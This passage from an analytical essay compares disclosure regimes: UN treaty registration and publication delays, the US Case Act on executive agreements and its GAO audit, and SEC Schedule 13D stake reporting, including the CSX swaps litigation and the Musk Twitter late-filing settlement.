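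Of the treaties that states submitted from 2009 to 2019, 61% came from the Western European and Others group, which includes Canada and Australia. Latin America and the Caribbean submitted 17%, the Asia-Pacific group 9%, Eastern Europe 8% and the African group 5%. The African group has 54 members and the Western group fewer than 30, so the average Western member submitted more than twenty times as many treaties as the average African member.

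Some of that gap arises because only one party needs to submit a treaty. If a European ministry submits a treaty with an African state, it counts as a European filing. Richer states probably also make more treaties. In 2017 the secretary-general suggested that some governments know little about the duty to register or lack the staff to do it. He did not mention secrecy, perhaps out of diplomacy, but forgotten and deliberately hidden treaties are equally absent from the register.

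International organisations file treaties more consistently than states do. Of about 6,200 treaties added to the register or its companion list between 1995 and 1999, states submitted 3,731, or 60%. Most of the rest came from specialised agencies, such as the World Bank, and from the United Nations itself, which must register treaties to which it is a party. The pattern fits the idea that a register's completeness depends heavily on whether filing is part of someone's routine work.

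### The cost of publication

Translation delayed the publication of treaties far more than registration did. By 1978 the delays were so long that the General Assembly feared they would undermine Article 102, and it allowed the Secretariat not to print some bilateral treaties in full. This "limited publication" covers narrow agreements on aid, trade or technical cooperation, agreements on organising conferences, and texts that a UN body will publish elsewhere. The Assembly extended the option to multilateral treaties in 1997. The *Treaty Series* still lists each such treaty's title, parties and dates, but readers have to request the text.

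Under a separate practice called partial publication, the Secretariat leaves out bulky technical annexes. When it registered the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization, it printed only the titles of the tariff schedules, because the full text would have filled 40 volumes. These omissions are reasonable, but side agreements also tend to appear in annexes and narrow technical agreements, and a reader who sees only a title has to trust that the omitted text contains nothing important.

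The shortcuts did not clear the backlog. In May 2020, the latest volume of the *Treaty Series* covered treaties registered in December 2013, and about 3,665 translation requests, totaling nearly 25,000 pages, were outstanding. Each volume holds 25 to 30 treaties, and one slow translation can delay them all. The delay matters less than it did when the series was only in print, because the original text is now online soon after registration. But an original in Hungarian or Lao may be of little use to readers who don't know the language.

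Governments disagree about who should pay to translate registered treaties. Spain suggested that states supply each treaty in at least one of the UN's six official languages, since they often negotiate in one. France, Belgium and Finland feared that a duty to translate would lead poorer governments to file less. The United States objected to dropping the English and French versions, because the register might then hold no reliable text of some treaties in any official language. Requiring more from states when they file would make each entry more useful but would probably reduce the number of entries.

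Little has changed since. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Strengthening and promoting the international treaty framework* (December 2023) acknowledged that limited resources for translation were still adding to the backlog of unpublished treaties. Khng (2025), a coordinator of the next resolution, told the Assembly's legal committee in *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng, Minister-Counsellor (Legal)* that it had completed its review of the regulations and turned to problems of registration and treaty practice. When the General Assembly adopted that resolution in December 2025, it nevertheless noted that some members still saw unresolved issues in the regulations. The *Treaty Series* had reached volume 3191 by October 2025, according to the United Nations Office of Legal Affairs' *Note by the Secretariat* (2025), up from 1,691 volumes at the end of 1999.

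### Did registration end secret alliances?

Defenders of registration can point to a decline in secret alliance terms. Such terms were common in the decades before the First World War and during it, but have been rare since 1945. The evidence comes from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues built from the texts of military alliances since 1815. It records whether the parties kept a whole alliance or some of its articles secret.

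The timing of the fall in secret alliances does not fit the sanction for failing to register treaties well. The rule was strictest between the wars, when unregistered treaties risked losing their legal force, yet France, Poland, Germany and the Soviet Union all made secret military or territorial agreements in those years. The sharp fall came under Article 102, whose sanction is much weaker. Registration may have helped more slowly, by making secrecy look disreputable and giving critics at home something to cite, but the alliance data cannot separate that effect from everything else that changed in 1945. Nearly every state joined the United Nations, so there are few non-members to compare with its members.

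In *Following the Leader* (2021), the political scientist Raymond Kuo offers a different explanation for the decline of secret pacts. He argues that after each great war the leading power builds a model alliance, which other states copy largely for status. In the late nineteenth century the model was the secret diplomacy of the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and after 1945 it was NATO, a public alliance with a permanent staff. In his account, secret pacts declined because the leading power stopped making them, and a filing rule had little to do with it.

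Kuo's *Secrecy among Friends* (2020) explains secret alliances by a government's need to hide them from its existing allies, who may object to a new promise that is hard to reconcile with the one they hold, rather than by the wish to surprise an enemy. In Bismarck's 1887 treaty with Russia, for example, Germany promised to stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia. Germany was also Austria-Hungary's ally, and it hid the promise from Vienna. It was in the same position as the supplier that sold the same March output to two buyers. If Kuo is right, the division of much of the world into two blocs after 1945 removed many of the motives for secrecy, because a state whose promises were all to one side had less to hide from its allies.

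Deterrence also gave governments a reason to publish their alliances, because a secret alliance could not frighten off the Soviet Union or the United States. Foreign bases and joint commands are hard to conceal in any case. Governments have also moved sensitive promises into instruments that they do not regard as treaties, which puts those promises outside Article 102 and the alliance data.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks. ATOP can include only alliances that someone has found, and its compilers rely partly on published collections such as the *Treaty Series*, which by definition hold no secret treaties. The secret pacts of 1914 and 1939 became public early because the governments that held them collapsed. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel, all members of the United Nations, signed a secret protocol at Sèvres, near Paris. Under it, Israel would attack Egypt, and Britain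 and France would then step in, supposedly to separate the armies. Anthony Eden, by then prime minister, had the British copy destroyed and told the House of Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack. The text survived in an Israeli archive and became public in 1996.

The evidence indicates that formal secret alliances became much rarer, but it only weakly supports registration as the reason.

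### The case for keeping some agreements secret

Article 102 covers every treaty, with no exception for secret ones, and even limited publication leaves the text available on request. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, thinks this ideal of openness is too strict. In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017), she argues that some secret commitments serve peace and security, and that modern ones are less dangerous than the pacts of 1914 because they mostly operate within limits that public law and public agreements have already set.

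A state's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency is public, but the detailed arrangements for inspecting particular plants are usually confidential because they describe buildings and equipment in ways that could help a thief or an enemy. Publishing these details would probably lead to fewer inspections, and other states can already learn from the public agreement what the inspectors are there to do.

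The end of the Cuban missile crisis is a harder case. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the assurance secret. This probably made it easier for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove his missiles from Cuba. A public trade might have failed because it would have looked like abandoning an ally under threat. When the Soviet side tried to put the understanding in writing, Kennedy handed the letter back. No register would have included this political promise, but it is the strongest kind of example for Deeks's view, because secrecy may have helped to avert a nuclear war.

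Deeks's defence depends on secret commitments staying within public limits, but only the parties and their lawyers can check this, and they have a reason to conclude that the limits have been respected. The League's secretary-general faced the same problem with the Franco-Belgian accord. Depositing secret texts confidentially with an independent official would solve part of this problem, but the United Nations has no such arrangement, and states would have to trust the official with their most sensitive texts.

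Even the Cuban bargain did some harm to people outside it. The Americans did not tell the government of Turkey, the ally whose missiles were at stake, about the deal. Leslie Gelb, a former American official, argued in 2012 that the concealment also misled later policymakers, who concluded that firmness alone had made Moscow back down and so became warier of compromise. Theodore Sorensen, one of President Kennedy's closest advisers, admitted only in 1989 that he had cut the explicit terms of the bargain from Robert Kennedy's memoir.

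## The US law on reporting executive agreements to Congress

A government can register with the United Nations only the agreements its foreign ministry knows about, and ministries often don't know what other departments have promised. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, usually called the Case Act, is a US law aimed at this problem. It requires the State Department to send Congress the international agreements that presidents and federal agencies make without seeking the Senate's consent. Outsiders can judge this register better than most others because researchers sued for the State Department's own filings and Congress later ordered regular audits.

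### Agreements made without the Senate

Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president or an agency makes without that vote, and it binds the United States under international law as fully as a treaty does. Most executive agreements rest on a statute in which Congress authorized them in advance, often in broad terms. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own powers, such as command of the armed forces. Executive agreements have made up well over 90% of the country's international agreements since the late 1930s, according to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020). Many are routine, such as an arrangement to share geological research with Kazakhstan, but others provide for stationing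 troops abroad or commit large sums in aid.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress set up a subcommittee to investigate American commitments abroad. It discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. Senator Clifford Case responded with a bill requiring the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect, with the most sensitive going only to the two foreign affairs committees. The bill put no limit on what a president could promise, but Case argued that the reports would let members decide which agreements should have come to the Senate as treaties.

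Unlike the League of Nations Covenant, the Act does not deprive an unreported agreement of legal force. Foreign governments would be unlikely to accept losing their rights because an American official had missed a deadline. The Act also imposes no fines, so F and L in the earlier condition for when concealment is worthwhile were both close to zero. The many agencies with little to gain from secrecy still had little reason to do the paperwork.

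Filing also takes two steps. If the US Geological Survey makes an agreement with Kazakhstan, the State Department must approve the negotiation and the signing, but the Survey may hold the signed copy. The Survey must then send that copy to the State Department, which sends it to Congress. If the Survey forgets, someone at the State Department has to notice that the signed copy of an agreement it approved months earlier never arrived. The federal government is then like a principal that has lost track of what its agents have promised.

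### Matching the government's own filings

The State Department attaches a one-page memo to each agreement it reports, giving the title, date, legal authority and a short explanation. Few people outside the government had seen one. Hathaway and colleagues requested the memos under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and had to sue to get them. In a settlement, the State Department produced 5,689 memos covering January 1989 to January 2017 and certified that these were all it had, apart from those on classified agreements.

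The researchers looked for each agreement in three other collections: the State Department's official online series, an abandoned State Department website that listed agreements reported from 2006 to early 2013, and HeinOnline, a subscription database whose texts the law librarian Igor Kavass had spent much of his career gathering. They recorded a probable match when the country and subject were the same and the dates were close, and then removed the mistaken matches.

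The official series held only 31% of the agreements that the State Department had reported to Congress, while HeinOnline held 83%. The law allowed the department to omit agreements of little public interest from the series, which may explain much of its low share. But for 605 memos, the researchers could not find the agreement's text in any collection, and the memo was apparently the first public evidence of nearly 300 of those agreements. State Department lawyers told the researchers that they considered HeinOnline more complete and reliable than the official series.

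The researchers also matched in the other direction, to test whether the State Department had reported everything it should have. They found 2,027 agreements in HeinOnline for which the department had produced no memo. Since the Act does not cover everything in the database, they read a random sample of 92. About 20% were Senate-approved treaties, 9% were not legally binding, and 2% were arrangements for carrying out an existing agreement, which might be exempt. Another 20% were perhaps too minor to count, though the researchers had little confidence in that judgment. They concluded that the department should have reported well over a thousand of these agreements and apparently had not. Applying the sample's shares to the whole group gives between about 1,000 and 1,400 missing reports, or very roughly 15% to 20% of all the agreements that Congress should have received.

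That estimate could be too high, because a missing memo does not prove that Congress never received the agreement. The researchers found no memo for the 2014 security agreement that kept close to 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan, and later learned that it had been misfiled. Staff found records of aid agreements with Afghanistan, worth $851 million in total, while moving offices. In such cases the State Department had either failed to report an agreement or failed to keep proof that it had.

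The estimate could also be too low, because the two records were not independent. For years the State Department sent Kavass copies of the agreements it was sending to Congress. He found others in the National Archives, but an agreement that an agency neither reported nor archived would probably appear in neither record. The gap between HeinOnline and the memos narrowed in later years, which the researchers attribute to HeinOnline's loss of access to official sources after Kavass's death in 2008, not to better reporting.

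About 17% of defence agreements in the combined data had no memo, compared with 45% of those on finance, trade and investment. Lawyers at the Office of the US Trade Representative thought a separate committee process let them bypass the State Department's approval procedure, but State Department lawyers disagreed. This dispute cannot explain most of the missing memos, because only about a fifth of the agreements without one were on trade.

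Hathaway and colleagues also graded the legal authority that each memo cited. They found that 44% cited a law expressly allowing the president to conclude international agreements. Another 32% cited a weaker authority, such as a power to negotiate or give aid, and 17% cited only laws that gave no arguable power to make an agreement. The most common citation in that last group only describes the duties of the secretary of state. Other memos cited the 285-page Foreign Assistance Act without naming a section.

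An agreement with a weak citation may still be lawful, because a better authority may have existed that nobody cited. Three quarters of the memos in the weakest group also invoked the president's constitutional powers. Treaty analysts prepared the memos, and until 2014 lawyers rarely reviewed them. Nobody in Congress caught the errors either. The former committee staff whom the researchers interviewed had no time to read the reports carefully, and none had ever checked whether a cited law supported the agreement. The researchers therefore wanted the government to publish nearly everything, so that journalists and interest groups could do some of the checking.

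### Moving deals into non-binding form

Congress had already closed one loophole in 1978, when it required officials to write down and report oral agreements, partly to remove any incentive to avoid written ones. A much larger loophole remained, because the Act covered only agreements that the parties meant to be legally binding. Governments could write down detailed promises, state that the document was only politically binding, and not have to report it to Congress. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

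In 2020 Hathaway and two colleagues doubted that officials were using non-binding documents on a large scale to avoid the Act. The three then collected such documents, and their later article in the *University of Chicago Law Review* drew on two databases that together held more than three thousand non-binding agreements. The total includes joint statements and communiqués as well as formal documents. It does not measure evasion, because a summit communiqué was never likely to be a binding agreement.

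According to Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, governments also choose a non-binding form because they can conclude such deals quickly and usually withdraw from them immediately. But Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, describes the growth of these deals as a way around the Case Act. Whether officials wanted speed or secrecy, they would have signed the same kind of document, with the same result for Congress.

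### The 2022 amendment

Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now report "qualifying" non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it.

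State Department regulations list factors for judging an instrument's significance, including whether it starts an important new policy, affects the rights of people in the United States, costs money, requires a change in the law, or interests Congress or the public. The agency that made the instrument applies this test first. It does not need the State Department's permission to conclude a non-binding instrument, so the department may have no earlier record to check.

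The amendment has a large exception for non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, however significant they are. Congress passed the Case Act after the discovery of undisclosed military arrangements, but officials can keep a military understanding out of the reports by making it non-binding under defence authority. They must still report binding defence agreements to Congress.

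Agencies must send every agreement covered by the amended Act to the State Department within 15 days of concluding it. The department reports to Congress monthly, covering each agreement once after it is concluded and again after it takes effect. Previously, Congress might not learn of an agreement until after it took effect, which could be months or years after it was signed. The reports must also explain the legal authority for each agreement. The department must publish the text and legal authority on its website within 120 days of the agreement's taking effect, down from 180 days under the old law. It need not publish classified texts, certain military and foreign aid agreements, technical details of projects under published agreements, or texts published elsewhere.

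Hathaway and colleagues had proposed copying the system for federal regulations, in which each agency names an officer responsible for filing. Congress adopted that part, so agencies must now appoint a chief international agreements officer. It did not adopt the system's other strength, the rule that an unpublished regulation generally cannot be used against someone who did not know about it. That rule would be hard to apply to executive agreements, because the other party is a foreign government with no control over American filing.

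### The first audit

Congress also ordered its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the amended law every three years for nine years. The first review, *International Commitments* (2026), covers the agreements and instruments that the State Department reported from October 2023 to March 2025. There were 311, of which 88 were non-binding, according to Hollis. GAO compared the date of each one with the date it reached Congress, then checked a random sample of 156 against the department's website as of July 2025.

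The State Department had reported 90 of the 311 agreements late at one or both of the required points, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. One agreement, concluded on 4 November 2024, was due by the end of December but reached Congress at the end of March. These figures from GAO and from Hathaway and colleagues show that late filing has been common for as long as anyone has measured it.

| Period | Reported late | Share |
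|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 132 of 520 | 25% |
| 1981 | 99 of 368 | 27% |
| 1993–1999 | not given | 13.5% |
| 2006–2013 | 643 agreements | about 40% |
| October 2023–March 2025 | 90 of 311 | 29% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last one covers non-binding instruments and two reporting points. Still, the amendment does not seem to have brought the figure below its 1978 level.

Publication was worse. Among the deals it had to publish, the State Department had posted the text and legal authority for an estimated 86%, but it had met the 120-day deadline for only 53%. (Hollis at one point treats the 53% as the share published at all.) The department had published all the non-binding instruments in the sample, and it had met the deadline for 78% of them, compared with 38% of binding agreements. Agencies blamed late filing on slow mail, translations and staff turnover.

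A reader looking for a deal has to search four web pages separately. One holds the texts of agreements, another holds the legal authority for them, and the other two hold the same information for non-binding instruments. An agreement's text and its legal authority have different reference numbers, so a reader cannot be sure of matching them.

GAO did not look for unreported deals. The 311 it counted are those that agencies gave to the State Department and the department passed on, so the audit measures how promptly deals were reported but gives little evidence of whether the register is complete. GAO did find reasons to doubt that it is. At the end of each month, the State Department asks over 100 agencies for their non-binding instruments and tells them to reply only if they have something to report. A missing reply could therefore mean that an agency made no deals or that it forgot to report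 one. The amendment also required a channel for State Department staff to report suspected breaches, which the department had not created as of May 2026.

The auditors also could not see how agencies judged significance. If an agency decided that a non-binding deal was unimportant, no one outside the agency had to review that decision. In its monthly request, the State Department did not ask for the legal authority behind a non-binding instrument. It covered all such instruments with one general statement about the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs.

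### The State Department's reply and events since

The State Department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations, including tracking how promptly agencies file and making the website easier to search. It rejected the recommendation that bore most directly on completeness, asking agencies to attest periodically that they had submitted everything or had nothing to submit. The department called this unreasonable and objected that "attest" has legal significance and that the Act does not require attestation. GAO changed the word to "confirm" but kept the recommendation, suggesting that once a year would be enough. The remaining recommendation was for written publication procedures, which the department said it already had, but GAO disagreed.

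A signed declaration would make one named official responsible for an omission, which matters because most omissions seem to come from neglect. It would not expose a deal that an agency was determined to hide. Hollis thinks decades of poor compliance justify the request, because officials build careers on negotiating agreements and gain nothing from reporting them.

He also believes that compliance has worsened since the audited period ended in March 2025. The Lawfare Institute, which publishes the magazine he wrote in, has sued over missing texts and legal explanations. According to the lawsuit, these concern deals on deporting foreign nationals to Latin America, on economic and defence partnerships in the Middle East, and on trade with allies. These are a plaintiff's claims, and no audit yet covers the period. On a three-year schedule, the next audit is due in about 2029.

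In 2026 the administration also sent Congress a memorandum concluded with Iran in Islamabad, without making clear whether it was reporting under the Case Act or under a 2015 law on nuclear agreements with Iran. The 2015 law gives Congress a review period before a president can lift certain sanctions, while the Case Act requires only that Congress be informed.

### The El Salvador notes

In March 2025 the United States and El Salvador exchanged diplomatic notes under which El Salvador would accept people transferred from the United States in return for funding and other support. That month the administration flew more than 200 people, most of them Venezuelans, to a Salvadoran maximum-security prison. Their lawyers wanted to know the terms, which were relevant to whether the United States still had any control over the prisoners.

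Before the amendment, the State Department could have withheld the notes from Congress simply because they were not legally binding. GAO classes them as a qualifying instrument but does not specify whether the department judged them significant or a letter from a member of Congress made them reportable. The department could have found them significant under several of its own factors, because they affected the rights of people in the United States, cost money and aroused intense public interest. If officials had still called them insignificant, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, could have made them reportable by writing to the secretary of state.

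The deadlines did little to help the people on the planes. For an instrument concluded in March, the monthly report to Congress was due by the end of April, and publication was due by late July if the notes also took effect in March. Even with full compliance, Congress would have learned of the deal weeks after the first flights, and the public months after them. The amended Act lets outsiders review such a deal but gives them no chance to stop it before officials carry it out.

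### Funding bans and written requests

Congress has twice restricted funding for agreements that were reported late. After the State Department missed the 60-day deadline for 65 agreements in 1986, Congress barred the use of federal money to carry out any late agreement until it received the text. The ban applied in fiscal years 1988 and 1989. Congress revived it for 2005 to 2007, after learning in 2004 that the State Department had failed to transmit over 600 agreements dating back to 1997.

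The ban resembled the 1921 jurists' reading of the League's rule, under which an unregistered treaty existed but its performance was suspended. The ban made L positive for any agency whose agreement needed money, and it put the loss on officials who wanted the project to go ahead. An aid agency waiting to pay for a clinic had a reason to send the State Department its paperwork. But the ban had little effect on agreements that might cost almost nothing to carry out, such as those to share intelligence or tax records. It also worked only if someone noticed that an unreported agreement was being funded.

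The evidence on the bans' effect is limited. The number of memos peaked at 278 for agreements that took effect in 2007, then fell sharply as the second ban expired. This would fit a weaker incentive to file, but Hathaway and colleagues could not tell whether the fall reflected fewer agreements, less reporting or a shift to non-binding documents. On the other hand, the period in which about 40% of reports were late includes part of the second ban. Hollis recalls that the bans were unpleasant for the State Department's lawyers but not enough to secure proper oversight.

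The written request costs nobody any money, and an agency can safely wait for one before it files. But once a committee's senior member asks for an instrument, officials cannot withhold it as insignificant. The minority party can make these requests too, and it has more reason to use them against the president when his own party controls Congress. A request does not make anyone more likely to discover a deal, because a senator has to hear of an instrument before asking for it. In the Salvadoran case, the flights had made the arrangement public.

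The old funding ban would not have stopped those flights either, because it applied only to binding agreements and took effect only after 60 days, by which time the government could already have paid. To affect a deal that officials carry out within days, Congress would have to withhold the first payment until it received the text.

Disclosure on request also depends on members of Congress making requests. The amended Act lets the senior members of the two committees request the text of lesser arrangements made under an existing agreement, and the State Department must supply it within 30 days. State Department officials told GAO that they had received no such requests in the 18 months under review.

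## Securities filings on share stakes and company contracts

Under US law, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares files a Schedule 13D, which reports the stake and any agreements about it. A listed company files a Form 8-K after certain important events, such as signing a major contract. Both go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, and anyone can read them for free in its online database, EDGAR. Hardly anyone outside the government loses money when the State Department files an agreement late, whereas when a large investor reports a share purchase late, other people may have sold their shares too cheaply in the meantime, and they can sue.

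### The 5% rule

Congress created the Schedule 13D filing in the Williams Act of 1968, when bidders could build up large stakes before shareholders or managers knew about them. The "beneficial owner" must file, meaning whoever has the power to vote the shares or decide on their sale, even if a bank holds them in its own name. Investors who don't seek to influence control of the company can usually file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. In 2022 the SEC received 8,433 initial filings on the short form and 1,161 on the long one, according to its *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023).

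A 13D filer must state where the money for its shares came from, its plans for the company, and its trades in the shares over the past sixty days. It must also describe any contract, arrangement, understanding or relationship concerning the shares, and attach written agreements on subjects such as voting, options and loans for the purchase. A fund that owns 6% of a company and has privately agreed with the founder to vote for a merger must disclose that agreement. The duty covers understandings without legal force, so an investor can't avoid it by making a deal non-binding, whereas agencies could under the original Case Act.

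### Investors who act together

Five funds with 4% each could control a company without any of them reaching the threshold. The Williams Act therefore treats investors who act together to acquire, hold or dispose of shares as a single person, called a "group". If the five funds agree to vote the same way, they form a group with 20% and must file.

An agreement to act as a group can be informal, and people who want to avoid filing are unlikely to write it down. Courts have to infer it from phone calls, meetings and the pattern of purchases. In 2022 the SEC proposed exemptions for some ordinary conversations among shareholders, but in 2023 it issued guidance on the existing test instead. Under that guidance, shareholders who only exchange views do not form a group. An investor who is about to file may form one with others by telling them about the filing to get them to buy, if they then buy.

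The same difficulty would arise with AI agents that buy in parallel without exchanging messages, because the law requires some agreement and similar conduct is only evidence of one.

### Trading before the filing

For more than fifty years, an investor had ten calendar days to file after crossing 5% ownership of a company's shares. In October 2023 the SEC cut this to five business days, effective February 2024. Filers must now report material changes within two business days, rather than "promptly", as the old rule required. They must also use a machine-readable format, which makes filings easier to compile and compare.

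The ten-day window let investors keep buying before sellers knew about their stakes. The SEC's staff extracted trading histories from 2,370 timely filings between 2011 and 2021 in which investors had mostly built their stakes on the open market. About 80% of the filers had finished buying by what is now the deadline, and only 3% bought a tenth or more of their final stake after it. The longer window mattered more to people who sold in its last days. Among 534 filings that used the full ten days, the share price rose about 3% more than the market between the seventh day after the investor crossed the disclosure threshold and the day after filing, and people who sold during those days missed most of this gain.

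Investors who opposed the change argued that they spend money looking for badly run companies and recover it by buying shares before the price rises. A shorter window could mean fewer such campaigns, which would also hurt shareholders who would have gained from them. The trading histories weaken this objection, because most filers did not use the extra days. But the data cover only campaigns that went ahead under the old rule, so they can't show how many investors a shorter deadline would discourage.

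Some traders seem to learn about a stake during the delay before the investor discloses it. The SEC cites Ryan Flugum and colleagues, who found unusual searches of EDGAR for the target company in the days before a filing. Each institution tended to search before the filings of one particular investor, which suggests a tip rather than a guess. Marco Di Maggio and colleagues found that the best clients of the broker handling an investor's purchases bought more of the target's shares than other institutions did. The SEC acknowledges that some of these buyers may help a campaign succeed, and that others may only have noticed heavy trading.

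Most investors finish buying within five business days, so a deadline of that length still leaves them plenty of time. Britain generally requires shareholders of its listed companies to report their stake within two trading days of reaching 3%.

### CSX and the swaps

A fund can also profit from a company's shares without owning any. In a cash-settled equity swap, a fund and a bank agree to exchange payments that track the price of, say, one million shares. If the price rises from $40 to $45, the bank pays the fund $5 million, and if it falls by $5, the fund pays the bank the same amount. The fund also receives the equivalent of any dividends and pays the bank interest. To protect itself, the bank normally buys a million shares. When the swap ends, the bank no longer needs them, and the fund is an obvious buyer.

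In late 2006 The Children's Investment Fund Management (TCI), a London hedge fund, began using such swaps to build a position in the American railway company CSX. It eventually had exposure to about 14% of the shares, spread across eight banks so that no bank would have to report a stake above 5%. TCI and another investor, 3G, wanted to replace some of CSX's directors. In December 2007 they disclosed that they were acting together, and CSX sued them before its 2008 shareholder meeting.

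In June 2008 the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, held that TCI had used the swaps to evade the filing rule and treated it as the owner of the banks' shares. He also found that TCI and 3G had formed a group much earlier than they had admitted. According to the 2011 opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, he permanently barred the funds from future violations. But he let them vote their shares, and four of their candidates joined the board.

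The appeals court upheld his decision on the votes. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Latest Round of CSX v. The Children's Investment Fund* explains that a court cannot cancel an investor's votes if the investor has corrected its filing in time for other shareholders to take account of it. The three judges could not agree on whether swaps made TCI an owner, so they left the question open. They also sent the group finding back to the trial court, which, according to Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Rules on Formation of Groups*, needed to establish whether the funds had agreed to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of CSX's shares. An agreement about swaps alone might not be enough.

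This was displacement, and the SEC has since closed only part of the gap. In 2022 it proposed treating some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares, though not holders of swaps like TCI's. It dropped the idea in 2023 and instead explained that existing law may already cover holders of cash-settled derivatives, for example if they use one to evade the rule. The 2023 rule also makes clear that 13D filers must disclose cash-settled swaps, but this applies only to investors who already have to file. A fund with 4.9% of the shares and swaps on another 10% may still not have to file.

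Under the decision on votes, an investor also loses little or none of its position by filing late, so L in the earlier condition for when concealment is worthwhile is close to zero. In Germany, a shareholder who fails to report a large stake loses the voting rights on those shares until it reports, and for six more months if it misreported the size of the stake deliberately or through gross negligence. A bidder who needs votes at the next meeting therefore has much more to lose there.

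### Musk's late filing on Twitter

In early 2022 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, bought shares in the social media company Twitter. According to the SEC, his stake passed 5% on 14 March and he should have disclosed it by 24 March. He disclosed it on 4 April, eleven days late, when he held 9.2%. Twitter's share price rose by more than a quarter that day. He had filed the short form for passive investors, and he switched to Schedule 13D the next day. The SEC alleged that he bought more than $500 million of shares after the deadline at artificially low prices, saving about $150 million at the sellers' expense.

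Musk called the delay inadvertent and accused the SEC of violating his right to free speech, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures; $1.5M fine imposed* (2026). The SEC sued him in January 2025, seeking a fine and repayment of the $150 million. The month before, its staff had asked for more than $200 million to settle, according to a letter from Musk's lawyers described in Bloomberg's *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite 'Significant Misgivings'* (2026).

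On 4 May 2026 the SEC added a trust in Musk's name as a defendant and asked the court to approve a settlement with it. The trust would pay $1.5 million, rather than the $150 million the SEC had sought, and accept an order not to break the filing rule again, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC would then drop the case against Musk himself, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026).

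Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026 but listed her objections. Gerut (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* that the SEC admitted it had never settled such a case with a trust but not its trustee or beneficiary. Musk was the trust's sole trustee and beneficiary. The SEC had dropped the repayment claim three minutes before asking for approval. The judge suspected that it had brought in the trust only so that Musk could say no court had ordered anything against him personally. But she could not rewrite the settlement, because her role was limited to checking that it met minimum standards of fairness.

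The SEC defended the settlement as the product of almost a year of negotiation, and cited the risk of losing in court and the cost of appeals, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites 'Red Flags'* (2026). It told the judge that it had not historically recovered the money investors saved by filing late, and that $1.5 million was the largest penalty it had ever obtained in such a case. The judge replied that comparisons with other cases were difficult because Musk's late filing had allegedly helped him take over the company and saved him $150 million.

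The case fits the earlier condition, G > pF + L, unusually well. If the SEC's allegations are true, G was $150 million and F was $1.5 million. Musk kept his shares and his votes, so L was zero. IBTimes UK's *Is This a One-Time Deal for Musk?* quotes the judge as calling the penalty "literally one percent" of the alleged saving. Concealment would have paid even if Musk had been certain of being caught. The $200 million penalty that SEC staff first wanted would have deterred an investor only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of paying it.

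This calculation relies on a $150 million figure that no court tested at trial, and F leaves out legal fees and private claims. The settlement gave nothing to investors who sold their Twitter shares during the delay, but they have their own suit in New York, which a judge let go ahead in March 2025. If they win a large award, it will do more to deter late filing than the SEC's penalty.

### Sweeps against late filers

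About 29% of the initial 13D filings in 2022 (roughly 340 of 1,161) were late. A late filing reveals the delay because it shows both the date on which the investor passed 5% ownership and its recent trades. The SEC can therefore easily find late filers, but it can't use this method to find investors who never file.

The SEC rarely punishes late filers. From time to time it brings a batch of cases together, known as a sweep. It charged 34 people and companies in September 2014 over late reports of holdings and trades, and began another series of sweeps in September 2023. The largest recent sweep, in September 2024, ended in settlements with 10 individuals and 13 firms that had failed to file or update Schedule 13D or 13G. The penalties totaled more than $3.8 million, according to Simpson Thacher's *Continued SEC Enforcement Sweep Leads to $3.8 Million in Penalties* (2024), and ranged from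 $10,000 to $200,000 for individuals and from $40,000 to $750,000 for firms. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Imposes Over $3.8 Million in Penalties for Late Reports* notes that SEC staff found the late filers with data analysis.

Thirteen firms equals about 4% of the number of late initial 13D filings in 2022. The true chance of a penalty is probably lower, because some of the firms had filed the short form and the SEC does not run a sweep every year. If a fund files late and saves 3% on another $20 million of shares it buys in the meantime, it saves $600,000. With a 4% chance of a $750,000 penalty, the expected cost is $30,000.

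Most investors file on time, though on those figures nearly all of them would gain by filing late. Investors who built their stakes on the open market, and so had the most to gain from delay, filed late only 11% of the time between 2011 and 2021. The rate was 34% for stakes that mostly came from mergers, private placements or executives' pay, where the share price had usually already reacted to the news. This suggests much late filing comes from neglect, as it does at the State Department. Professional investors probably file on time because they have lawyers who track the deadlines and clients who would dislike a scandal.

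As of late 2026, the Musk settlement was the clearest indication of the SEC's position. It set a record penalty of $1.5 million and required no repayment, which leaves an investor with a very large stake little to fear from the SEC. A smaller fund can't count on the same treatment, and the judge asked whether other alleged violators would get it.

### Company contracts on Form 8-K

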